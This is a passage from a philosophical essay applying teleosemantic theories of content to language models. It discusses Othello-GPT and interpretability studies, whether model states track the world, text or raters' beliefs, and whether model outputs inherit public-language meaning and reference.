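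A theory that starts from the receiver would have suggested this code. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and the same computation works for both players if the signal marks each disc as *mine* or *yours*. A code for disc colour carries the same information, given whose turn it is, but the later layers use the *mine* or *yours* form.

The network therefore has a plausible sender in the layers that compute the board state, a plausible receiver in the layers that use it to predict legal moves, and a history in which tracking the board lowered the error. Researchers can also produce something like misrepresentation by editing the internal state so that it stands for a white disc where the list of moves implies a black one. The network's prediction is then wrong for the actual game. Such errors probably also occur without intervention. When a probe's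 reading differs from the real board, researchers can check which of the two boards the network's predictions fit. If they fit the probe's board, the mistake is in the network's signal and not just in the probe.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network trained on Othello to show that a model can do more than predict the next word. The contrast is a little misleading, because the function of the network's internal representation of the board is to help predict the next move. The predictions also don't always depend on that representation. Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network partly relies on a simpler method late in a game, when most empty squares are legal moves. An internal state can therefore be the right signal at one stage of a game and contribute little at another.

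### Following a state to its users

The Othello interventions show that something later in the network uses the board, without identifying every component that does. More recent work follows the connections in much larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They described its activations as combinations of *features*, recurring patterns that people can often label. They traced how features influenced one another in a more readable replacement for the model, then tested the results by changing activations in the original.

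In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The later computation therefore responded to the intermediate pattern in a way that suited whichever U.S. state it stood for.

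Another prompt gave the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" were active, and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to suit the new ending.

The two cases show why it matters which computations use a state. Chalmers points out that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system wouldn't reveal whether it was representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*, or whether the content was a goal, a belief or a supposition. A probe might detect *Texas* and *rabbit* in the same way, but later computations use the Texas pattern as a fact to work from and the rabbit pattern as a target to write towards. On a teleosemantic reading, the first is mainly descriptive and the second mainly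 directive. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of a signal and its receiver. When the same model continues a text with a fixed line width, it can start new lines in the right places, although its input is chunks of text with no image of the page. Early components add up the lengths of these chunks and represent the running count as a position along a curve in the space of activations. Other components, called attention heads, combine this count with the line width to estimate how much room is left. Later components compare the remaining room with the length of the next word. Interventions confirmed these roles.

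The researchers also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the counting. The resulting errors are better examples of misrepresentation than a state an experimenter has overwritten, because the network's own sender produces the wrong count from an ordinary input. The frog's eye fails in a similar way when a pellet moves past it.

### Whether meaning explains what the network does

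Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues that semantic properties don't explain the behaviour of systems like ChatGPT. Her *Functioning Criterion* holds that a system understands meaning only if the contents of its states, and the relations between those contents, causally explain what it does. She allows that a computer driven only by its formal properties might meet this condition, provided the contents explain its behaviour better than other properties do.

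In her view, statistics explain it better. Word2vec learned which words occur near each other, and later models learned to predict the next word. Because people use words meaningfully, patterns in where words occur correlate with what they mean, and a system that follows those patterns will appear to follow the meaning. On this *Statistical Hypothesis*, the systems reflect meaning that exists in the text as a whole, but they do not themselves have the function of representing anything.

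Titus's claim that the ordinary meaning of "cat" isn't needed to explain word2vec's predictions fits quite well with Mallory's conclusion. If the vectors are about the contexts of words, their contents are facts about where words appear, and Titus is right. Titus and Mallory disagree over whether such vectors represent anything at all. But Titus is asking about understanding and natural-language meaning, which is much more than Mallory claims for the vectors.

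The interventions make her hypothesis harder to defend for the Othello network. A purely statistical explanation would have to account for why changing one pattern changes the predictions exactly as changing one disc would change the legal moves, even in impossible positions, for which the training games contain no statistics. If the network combines many smaller regularities about neighbouring squares, and together these track the discs and apply the rules to them, then they are how the network represents the board, not an alternative to the claim that it does.

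Titus anticipates this kind of evidence. She agrees that causal abstraction is a promising way to look for sensitivity to meaning, but argues that a study of BERT, an earlier language model, doesn't provide strong evidence of it. She also stresses that these systems are optimised for predicting text. That is their training goal, but it doesn't determine the functions of their parts. Some layers can contribute to prediction by tracking a board, as hearts contribute to fitness by pumping blood.

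Her challenge remains stronger for ordinary language. Replacing the Texas pattern with the California one shows that an intermediate pattern affects the network's answer, and that the effect depends on which U.S. state the pattern corresponds to. It doesn't show whether the pattern is about a place or about the role of the word "Texas" in sentences, since either would lead to "Austin". The interventions make it difficult to deny that there is a signal, but they leave open what its content is.

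### Whether the theory presupposes a user of signals

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) grants that teleosemantics can specify what a signal means, but denies that it can explain how a physical system with no representations comes to have states that guide it because of what they are about. Wu accepts that natural selection presupposes no meaning. However, teleosemantics applies to a state only if something downstream uses it in the right way. Wu argues that such use already belongs to a system organised around content, so the theory presupposes what it is supposed to explain. Wu makes a similar complaint about several other theories of mind, but doesn't claim that any of them is wrong about the questions it was designed to answer.

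The two-weight network suggests a reply. Before training, the second weight already multiplies whatever number the first produces. This is use in a causal sense, and it can be described without mentioning content. The weights then change because of their joint effect on the error, and the activation has a condition it is supposed to match only after that change. Skyrms's learners start in the same way, with a receiver that acts at random on each colour. The foraging robots are even closer to what Wu asks for, because they could evolve to approach a light that did not have the function of informing them. In each case the system needs a mechanism that the activation, colour or light can affect, but the mechanism doesn't have to treat it as meaningful already.

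Wu could answer that a modeller built the channel between sender and receiver in all these examples. That is true, and teleosemantics alone doesn't explain where nervous systems or layered networks came from. But biology and engineering can explain, without mentioning representation, how one part comes to affect another, so this gap doesn't make the account circular.

Wu, however, is concerned with something more demanding than a simple signal, a state that typically supports inference and the combination of contents, and whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just for an observer. During training, errors feed back to the weights, so failure affects the system. After training, the weights stay fixed, and an incorrect board state in the Othello network affects only the next prediction. A teleosemanticist would say that the earlier history still determines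 what counts as an error, as it does for a frog that never learns from the pellets it swallows. Someone who requires a system to register its own mistakes will not accept that, but many animal signals would also fail this requirement.

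## Whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text

The Texas pattern that took a language model from Dallas to "Austin" could be about a place, or only about how people use a word. If training has given the pattern a function, that function could be to track which state Dallas is in, or what people tend to write about Dallas. The two usually agree, because most people who write about Dallas know where it is. They differ when many writers share a mistake, or when the facts change before the texts do.

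### A link to the world through text

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used an imaginary octopus to express the doubt about systems trained on text. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, imitating the other's replies. It has never been able to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts, so it seems unable to represent them.

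Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a language model can do better than this suggests, even without a camera or a body. They take two conditions from teleosemantic theories:

1. The model's state carries information about something in the world because of a causal connection with it.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Text causally connects a language model to the world. People who had seen fires wrote about them, so patterns in their writing carry information about fires, and a network trained on the writing picks up some of it. The connection is indirect, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that we also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through books and instruments. They admit that models differ substantially from animals in depending entirely on such indirect connections.

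Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant hurdle here because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The word "coconut" is thus poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. But a model's state could still carry information about coconuts in general, such as that they grow on palms, which even stories about imaginary coconuts tend to get right. The first condition is therefore fairly easy to meet, and most of the disagreement is about the second.

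### What prediction alone can select for

In pre-training, the loss depends only on how much probability the model gives to the next piece of text. Goldstein and Levinstein deny that this means the model can't represent the world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how prediction might favour states that represent it. They argue that there are far more ways of expressing facts than there are facts. Suppose a collection of text covers 1,000 cities and has 50 ways of saying which country a city is in. A network could memorise all 50,000 sentences, or it could store the 1,000 facts and the 50 forms of expression separately, which makes 1,050 items. The second method takes much less space and also works for combinations the network has not seen.

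They support this with the mathematical result that minimising the prediction loss is equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text. They argue that if a structured part of the world produced the text, that compression will reflect the structure.

Dalla Riva's proofs about ideal predictors, in his work on "task ecologies", also concern this pressure. Prediction requires some distinctions and not others. Suppose half of the diary entries in a collection describe rainy days and half describe dry ones, and at a certain point in each entry the next word is either "wet" or "dry". It is "wet" 90% of the time for rainy days and 10% for dry days. A model that infers the weather from the earlier text can predict this word with an average loss of 0.47 bits. A model that doesn't can do no better than 1 bit. Training therefore favours a state that separates the two kinds of day. If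 the weather made no difference to what people wrote, separating them would not reduce the loss.

However, the same state separates two kinds of diary entry. People write what they believe, so the text depends on the facts only through the writers' beliefs. If most writers thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the 1,050-item network would benefit from storing that mistake. The argument from compression makes it likely that a network will store something the sentences depend on, but doesn't show whether that is the facts or people's beliefs about them.

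Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pre-training can select for tracking the world in limited domains. Their main example is the Othello network. They point out that games are unusual because strict rules determine which moves are legal, while ordinary text is much messier. The example is also a little odd as evidence that a network tracks the world, since in one version of the experiment a program generated the games and nobody played them on a physical board. But the network did internally track the state of the board, which the list of moves leaves out, so it did more than record which moves occur together.

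Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest a third way for a model to acquire such functions, through examples in its prompt. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an earlier language model, examples of colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for them, and it did well when asked for the codes of other colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model may select activations that suit the task as it processes such examples, although its weights don't change. This stretches the idea of selection a long way, because the examples influence the answer but nothing in this procedure feeds back from the answer's success. The activations more plausibly get derived functions from the weights that produce them, as a new bee dance does from the bee's dancing mechanism.

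### Warsaw, Kraków and maps inside a model

Many researchers have looked for representations of the world in language models by comparing the structure of the models' activations with the structure of things in the world. Abdou and colleagues gave models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive, and found modest but statistically significant matches between the distances among the models' activations and the similarities among the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations.

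Williams warns against treating such matches as representations of colours or places. If the statistics of colour words have the same structure as the colours, a model that relied only on those statistics would match the colours as a side effect. He follows Shea in requiring that the system *exploit* the match. This means that later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the ones outside.

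Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a particular vector to its activations at certain layers. Adding the same vector while the model was processing another country often moved the model towards that country's capital, for example from China to Beijing, but had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams takes this as a hint that some models work with the relation between countries and capitals, and not just with separate pairs of words.

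What counts as success depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard about it yet. "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. He determines a model's task by asking what stabilised its behaviour in training. Pre-training raised the probability of "Warsaw" because the word occurred in the text, and would have done the same if the text had been false.

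Even so, a purely pre-trained model could use the facts to predict text. For instance, to continue a passage by someone bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then alter them. Or it might go directly from one class of words to another, without using the real relation between countries and capitals.

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using cases where the facts and the text differ. For example, he suggests that "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers would adjust the arrangement of activations at some layer to match the real capitals more closely, and separately adjust it to match the word statistics more closely. If the first change improves prediction more than the second, the model was probably exploiting the match with real capitals. For a pre-trained model, improvement has to be measured by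 how well it predicts text, not by how many of its answers are true.

Nobody seems to have done exactly this experiment. The closest one Williams discusses is by Chen and colleagues, who changed the activations of two pre-trained models along the directions corresponding to latitude and longitude. Moving the activations away from a city's real coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country. But the researchers scored the answers for truth, although training had rewarded only probable text. They also didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activations matched the word statistics. The result shows that the models use something map-like, but not that its function is to match the Earth.

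### What training for accuracy adds

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, Butlin (2021) had already distinguished linguistic tasks from other tasks. He argued that a pure language model can't represent the concrete objects people talk about, because it performs only linguistic tasks. He considered a chatbot a better candidate, because it may perform tasks that concern the world outside language.

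Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when developers reward a model for accurate answers during post-training, the model keeps internal states that carry information about the world because that information makes its answers more accurate. Those states then have the function of carrying it. A model can often invent facts and still have states whose function is to track facts, just as vervets' eagle calls can have the function of signalling eagles even if most of the calls are false.

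Developers usually want a model to be helpful and harmless as well as accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that these standards also involve the world, because advice is helpful only if it works. Their argument is weaker here than for factual accuracy, which is their clearest case. A rater who compares two bread recipes usually reads them without baking either, so the reward depends on whether a recipe looks as if it would work.

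Williams agrees that post-training changes the model's task. If raters reject a false answer because it is false, its falsity helps to cause the change in the weights, which never happens in pre-training. If Poland's capital then moved to Kraków, a model trained this way would be making a mistake when it answered "Warsaw", while a purely pre-trained one would not.

Jumbly Grindrod, whom Coelho Mollo and Millière quote, finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" like post-training could make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since pre-training produces most of what makes language models impressive and post-training only improves their performance on particular tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's content has little to do with how impressive it is. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complex machine might produce impressive outputs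 without any. A small amount of training can change what counts as success even if it hardly changes what the model can do.

The reply works, and it fits how we think about other functions. Feathers may first have evolved for warmth, and a short period of selection for flight would be enough to give them a second function. Developers have also come to rely more on post-training since the debate began, so post-training is now harder to call marginal.

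Post-training can give a state a function only if the state affects the answers that developers reward. Suppose raters asked about hundreds of capital cities but never about the depths of lakes. The model's states for capitals might then be about the world, while its states for lakes would have only the functions that pre-training gave them. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the argument covers only the domains where training emphasised accuracy. A defender could say that the same mechanism handles both subjects, so its function extends to lakes, but whether it does handle both depends on the particular network.

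### Facts or raters' beliefs

A rater can reward an answer only for seeming true to them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have serious trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs.

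Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and raters approve any answer they believe. The raters are right about 95 of the questions, and they all make the same five mistakes. Answers based on a state that tracks the facts would get 95 approvals, while answers based on a state that tracks the raters' beliefs would get 100. If the network can develop either state, training will favour the latter.

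Even on the other 95 questions, the raters' beliefs seem to explain the model's approvals better than the facts do. The model would have earned the same approvals if the facts had been different, as long as the raters' beliefs stayed the same, and it would have lost them if only the beliefs had been different.

A defender might answer that the raters' beliefs are only a means by which the facts affect training, as light is only a means by which a fly affects a frog's eye. But light without a fly doesn't feed the frog, whereas the model gets its full reward for agreeing with a rater's false belief. Agreement with the raters explained the model's success, so on Millikan's rule the state is about what they believe.

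The example assumes that the raters share their mistakes. Suppose instead that 95 of every 100 raters are right about each question, but different raters are wrong about different questions. Raters now approve the true answer 95% of the time on every question, and the model can't improve on this unless it knows who is rating it. What most raters believe is always true, so the rewards no longer favour one state over the other. The raters nearly always agree despite having different sources and weaknesses, and the obvious explanation is that the facts led them to the same answer. On Shea's rule, it is now reasonable to say that the facts provide the content, since they explain agreement that would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

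The network's internal structure also matters. To earn all 100 approvals in the original example, it might track the facts and store the five shared mistakes as exceptions. One of its states would then have the function of tracking facts, and another the function of adjusting answers to suit the raters. This resembles Williams's model that starts with the real capitals before imitating someone who gets them wrong. Researchers could look for this structure by removing the adjustment and checking whether the five answers become true, which would show that the network already had the facts.

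Training on human judgements doesn't seem to always redirect a model's states towards raters' beliefs. It probably does so on subjects where raters share a misconception or can't check the answer. Where raters check carefully and make independent mistakes, the facts explain more of what training reinforces.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues instead that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct, and do not directly represent the world. He applies accounts of what scientific models represent, so his conclusion is about the language model as a whole. It could be correct even if some activation inside the model had the function of tracking a capital city.

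The conference paper also argues that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world. If that is right, this dispute matters less than it might seem. A model whose states tracked only what doctors believe about drug doses would still answer most questions about doses correctly, and perhaps it would understand the subject in some sense. But its mistakes would differ from those of a model whose states were about the doses themselves. When doctors are wrong about a dose, a state that agrees with them is correct if it is about their beliefs but false if it is about the dose.

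### Whether the link to the world is borrowed

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a real kind of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog has to cope with the world its states are said to represent, and goes hungry if they are wrong, whereas a language model only has to produce acceptable text. A rater judges the model's answers using beliefs she got from her own dealings with the world, but the model receives only a number from her. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world is borrowed from the rater.

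Taking a standard of success from someone else does not by itself seem to be a problem, since sheepdogs got theirs from their breeders. Cojocariu could answer that breeders tested their dogs on real sheep, while raters test a model only by reading what it writes. This objection is better because it concerns what success depended on, not who chose the standard, and it again raises the question of whether the facts or the raters' beliefs explain the rewards.

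Cojocariu also argues that a state can have causes in the world without being coupled to it. A fly controls the activity of a cell in the frog's eye, and the activity stops if the fly disappears. No fire in the world controls a language model's states in this way. He imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum and dust storms have replaced rain. Until someone trains the model on new text, it might still recommend going outside for fresh air. Cojocariu compares it to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

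The recommendation is bad, but teleosemantics would expect a state with content to be able to go wrong in this way. Shea's robot makes the same kind of mistake when someone moves its charger, and an animal's memory of food goes out of date when another animal eats the food. The Mars case shows that a model lacks the continuous contact with the world that perception provides, but the model's states could still have been about Earth.

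Cojocariu also compares language models with pictures. A photograph of a cat preserves the cat's shape and colouring, and the cat caused it, but he denies that the photograph refers to the cat. He thinks a language model is even further from referring, like a computer-generated picture of a cat that never existed. A teleosemanticist can agree that resemblance and a causal history aren't enough for reference. But the photograph has no part that uses the image, whereas the Othello network's later layers use its board state and perform worse when that state is wrong.

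A more basic disagreement lies behind these arguments. Cojocariu holds that an organism is connected to the world through its lived encounters, before it has any representations, and that a system trained on text can't recover those encounters afterwards. He also thinks no test conducted in language could detect the difference. Someone who accepts this will think no history of selection on text is enough, however closely the rewards followed the facts. But this view is a rejection of the teleosemantic account of content, so it can't show that language models fail to meet that account's conditions.

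### When a program or a proof checker decides

Developers can also reward a model without using raters. Suppose the 100 questions ask whether certain programs will run without crashing, and a computer runs each program and rewards the model for a correct prediction. If the raters are still right about 95 of the questions, the model earns 100 rewards by tracking the facts but only 95 by tracking the raters' beliefs.

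The checking can also be faulty. If the test machine has an unusual setting that reverses two of the results, a state that tracks the facts scores 98, while one that tracks the machine's results scores 100. The original difficulty then returns on a smaller scale, because training can favour a state that tracks whatever the test measures, although what it measures isn't a belief. Human beliefs can matter again if a person has to write down the correct output for each program, because training will reward reproducing any mistakes in that list.

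A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a model finds a proof of a theorem that nobody has considered, there were no beliefs about the theorem for it to track and no sentences stating it. The claim that fine-tuning redirects states towards human beliefs therefore doesn't fit training with a proof checker well. A critic could still say that the model's success depends only on text, because a formal proof is a string of symbols. That is true in one sense, but whether a proof is valid is a different matter from how often its symbols occur together, and a state that tracks validity can be wrong even when every mathematician would make the same mistake.

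### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera would not settle the matter, even though a camera connects a system to things without anyone describing them. In an early version of their paper, they imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The recordings contain much more information about the world than text does, but the network still learns from people's interactions with things rather than its own, and it is trained only to match the next clip.

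The same reasoning applies to real systems. They differ in what their training rewarded, and in whether it changed the language model at all:

| System | How it connects language with images or movement | Coelho Mollo and Millière's view |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | learns to match photographs with their captions | probably has no states about the world |
| Flamingo | links an image network to a finished language model | has whatever content the language model had |
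| SayCan | uses a finished language model to break instructions into steps for a robot | has whatever content the language model had |
| RT-2 and OpenVLA | train the model itself to turn images and instructions into movements | may gain new content from that training |

CLIP raises a difficulty like the one with raters. If someone has labelled a photograph of a fox "cat", training rewards CLIP for matching the photograph with "cat", so success depends on what the person wrote, even though the photograph came from a real fox. Still, a network that has to match millions of photographs with mostly accurate captions might do best by recognising what the photographs show. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that predicting text can select for tracking the world in some domains, so they may be a little too quick to doubt that matching pictures with captions can do so too.

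SayCan's developers didn't train the language model further on the robot's successes and failures, so having a body gives the language model's states no new functions. RT-2 and OpenVLA are different because training on robot data changes the model that interprets the instruction. More recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, also combine images and language with information about the robot's body and movements.

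Even here it matters how the robot learns. Many robots learn by copying recorded demonstrations and are rewarded for matching the demonstrator's movements. Suppose a person moved a robot arm 30 cm to the left to pick up a cup. The robot succeeds in training if it predicts that movement, whether or not a cup is there. Tracking the cup is a very good way to predict the movement, much as tracking the board helps to predict moves in Othello, but the reward doesn't depend directly on lifting anything. If the robot instead tries its own movements and gets a reward when a sensor detects the cup's weight in its gripper, the cup's position helps to explain each reward without a human judgement or recording in between. This case is close to that of the robot that learned where its charger was, and it gives the strongest reason to say that a machine's states are about things in the world.

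The states might not be about cups as we think of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a system with such an unusual history may have "partly or fully alien" contents. A robot that has learned only to lift things might have a state that means *something that can be gripped from the left*, which would cover a cup, a shoe and a drawer handle. A researcher who tested it only with cups could easily label the state "cup".

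### Systems that use tools

A language model can also search the web, run programs and keep notes. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, or a process that extends over many steps. They suggest that different components may get different contents from their own histories and functions.

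Suppose again that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków since the model's training. The model finds a report of the change online, writes "capital: Kraków" in its notes and later uses the note to answer a question. The pattern training left in its weights still favours "Warsaw". If that pattern is about Poland's capital, it is now false, while the note is true. It would be misleading to ask what the system as a whole represents as the capital, because two of its parts represent different cities.

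How the note gets its content depends on how the developers built the system. If they trained the model on tasks that it could complete only by writing useful notes and reading them later, the mechanisms for writing and reading have a joint history, and a new note can get a derived function from them. If the developers connected a finished model to a notebook, training did not fit those mechanisms to work together in this way. The model has a history of using text in its input, which may be enough to make it a receiver, but it may write notes only because it is instructed to.

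The search tool also has a history of selection, since its developers kept the versions that found what people were looking for. But its function may be to find popular pages, and those can be wrong. A model rewarded for completing its task, rather than for repeating the page, may learn to compare several sources before it writes a note. The note can then have the function of recording the capital, even if the search tool's function is only to find popular pages.

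## Whether a language model's sentences have the meaning of the public language

When a language model writes "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", the receiver is usually a person who reads English. Williams imagines that Poland has just moved its capital to Kraków. In that case, an internal state that is only about what people write is still correct, but the sentence seems to be false. If the sentence is false, it has a meaning that the internal state lacks, and the obvious source of that meaning is the English language.

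### How a word gets its function

Millikan applies her theory to public words as well as to animal signals and brain states. According to Jacob, in *Millikan’s Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, she treats words as tools that people copy from one another. A screwdriver's function is to turn screws because people kept making screwdrivers for that purpose, and it keeps this function even if its owner only opens paint tins with it. Similarly, English speakers keep saying "salt" because hearers respond by thinking about salt or passing it, which usually suits both speaker and hearer. Another sound would have worked equally well, but speakers use this one because earlier speakers did, which makes it a convention.

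Whole sentences have functions too. A statement's function is to give the hearer a true belief, and a command's is to get the hearer to act. A statement performs its function by matching how things are, much as a bee's dance matches the location of nectar. Statements can keep this function even though hearers don't believe everything they hear, just as the eagle call keeps its function despite many failures.

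A speaker's purpose may differ from the function of the sentence. A forger who writes "This is a Vermeer" wants the buyer to believe something false, but the sentence still has the function of producing a true belief. On Millikan's view, then, the public meaning of a sentence doesn't depend on what a particular speaker has in mind, so a sentence might have its public meaning even if the speaker has nothing in mind.

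### Copying by ants, parrots and photocopiers

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a language model's sentences can be meaningful even if the model has no internal states with content. He doubts that models have such states, partly because he finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether they do. A model learns from an enormous amount of text in which people used words for their usual functions. When it writes "salt", it does so because earlier writers used the word in similar places, so the new "salt" belongs to the same lineage as theirs.

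Something can look like a sentence without descending from earlier uses of its words. An ant crawling over a beach might happen to trace "Nero played while Rome burned", but nobody's earlier use of those words explains the shape of its path. Grindrod therefore requires that a word's function help explain why the word appears on a given occasion. He thinks language models meet this condition because their training has picked up many of the factors that lead people to choose one word over another.

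The condition needs tightening, because a parrot that squawks "salt" might meet it too. The parrot learned the word from people, who said it often because it was useful. A better test is what would be different if people had used the word differently. Suppose English speakers had always called sugar "salt" and salt "sugar". A model trained on their writing would recommend putting "sugar" on icy roads. The parrot might have learned a different sound, but it would squawk at much the same moments.

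A photocopier fails this test even more clearly, since it copies a coffee stain as faithfully as a word. Yet a photocopied fire notice means what the original meant. So a copy of a whole text can keep its meaning even if the machine that made it isn't sensitive to how people use words. That sensitivity matters when the machine puts the words together itself.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the idea that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, the text the models produce can only inherit its meaning from text that people wrote, which is hard to explain when a model writes a sentence nobody has written before.

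Lederman and Mahowald begin with a program that copies single words at random from a pile of books. Each word keeps its meaning, as it would on a photocopy. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because its words are next to each other only by accident. Another program takes the same sentence and changes the name. It may produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

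A program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one falls between these two. It is as likely to write "plays" after "Euclid wrote" as after "Shakespeare wrote", so nothing connects the beginning of the sentence with the end. Modern models connect them much better. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these models are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible, since they would produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. On their view, the words in a new sentence inherit their meanings from earlier uses, and this sensitivity supplies the "glue" that joins them.

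A sender that only copies sentences needs no function of its own. To write new ones, it needs at least a reliable way of following the language's conventions, and pre-training shapes a model to do that. This gives the model the function of continuing text as writers would, while the function of informing readers belongs to the English sentence. The cooperation that Millikan requires took place between earlier writers and their readers, and the model uses the results of that cooperation. A false sentence can therefore fail at its own function even if the model did what its training selected it to do.

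Lederman and Mahowald call this kind of meaning derivative, and contrast it with the basic meaning of words that come directly from an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. Grindrod objects that they restrict basic meaning to such agents by definition, and asks whether a model without those mental states could still use words the way ordinary speakers do. In any case, a model's sentence, unlike a fuel gauge, doesn't need a present reader to have meaning. If a model writes a sentence overnight and nobody ever reads it, the sentence can still be true or false because of how people used its words in the past.

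For some words, a history of use isn't enough to determine what a speaker means. Jacob gives the example of a woman in Paris who says on the phone that it is raining, and means that it is raining in Chicago. The hearer can't learn which city she means from the history of the word "raining", so he has to work out what she is thinking. If a model writes the same sentence in reply to a question about Chicago, the conversation determines which city the sentence is about. If the model writes it unprompted, perhaps nothing determines the city. Grindrod accepts that much more work is needed on words such as "that", whose reference changes with the situation.

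### Robespierre's name in a model's text

Names are the best case for inherited meaning. Suppose a model writes that Robespierre died in 1794. Nobody alive has met Robespierre, so everyone who uses his name depends on other people's words.

Grindrod uses the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, on which a community associates a shared body of information with each name. *Producers* can recognise the bearer and add to the information, as Robespierre's colleagues could. *Consumers* rely on what the producers supplied. (These are not Millikan's producers and consumers of signals.) Some of the information can be false without changing whom the name refers to. We are all consumers when we talk about Robespierre, and Grindrod argues that a model is one too. Unlike us, a model is a consumer of every name, including those of people who are alive and easy to meet.

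His evidence is that models have stored the sort of information that goes with a name. Given the sentence "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, a system should recognise that Barbara is a person, the UK a place and the NHS an organisation. Early models such as BERT and GPT-2 showed promising results on such tasks.

Evans thought speakers must also intend to take part in the practice of using a name. Grindrod drops this requirement because intentions may be needed to set up a convention without being needed every time someone follows it. The requirement also helps settle which person a speaker means when several share a name, but he suggests the rest of the conversation might do that instead.

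Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In their example, a man called Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the sentence. It is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke has never met Peano and his only belief about him is wrong, but he can refer to him because a chain of uses connects Luke's word to the man. The names in a model's training text have such histories too, so Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that the names in its output may also refer.

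Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that they have left intention out of the chain. In Saul Kripke's original account, each person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the related point that someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature. Luke's ignorance therefore shows that reference is possible without knowledge, but not that it is possible without intention.

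Ostertag argues that causal history alone can't determine what a word refers to. Whenever people used "water" near water, oxygen was present too, because water contains oxygen. The word's history includes both, so that history alone doesn't explain why "water" refers to water and not to oxygen.

This is the problem of the frog and the fly, and functions help with it here too. People who asked for water wanted something to drink or wash in, and oxygen by itself would have been no use to them. People kept using the word because of the benefit they got from water. Functions don't settle exactly how pure a sample has to be to count as water, but that is a problem for human speakers as much as for machines. Ostertag notes that even chemists vary what they count as water from one experiment to another.

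Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to externalism itself. They allow that the argument has some force for names like "Peano" and terms like "water", but ask what "democracy" or "love" could trace back to, and where a model is when it writes "here". Their more basic objection is that people, not words, refer. On their view, an ant's trail and Luke's message give a reader's language faculty the same kind of data, and the difference is in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something.

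They imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences, and suppose that it writes as well as any other model. They think its fluency would obviously have no philosophical importance. An externalist can agree, and should welcome the example. This model writes as well as an ordinary one, but nobody ever used the sentences it learned from. If that difference matters, then history matters, which is the view of Millikan and of Mandelkern and Linzen.

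Baggio and Murphy want readers to be able to call a machine's claims true or false. They therefore say that a model's text can be *about* Robespierre, as it would be if a person had written it, although neither the model nor its words refer to him. A teleosemanticist could accept most of this, because "Robespierre" can have the function of directing readers' thoughts to a particular man even if the model doesn't refer to him.

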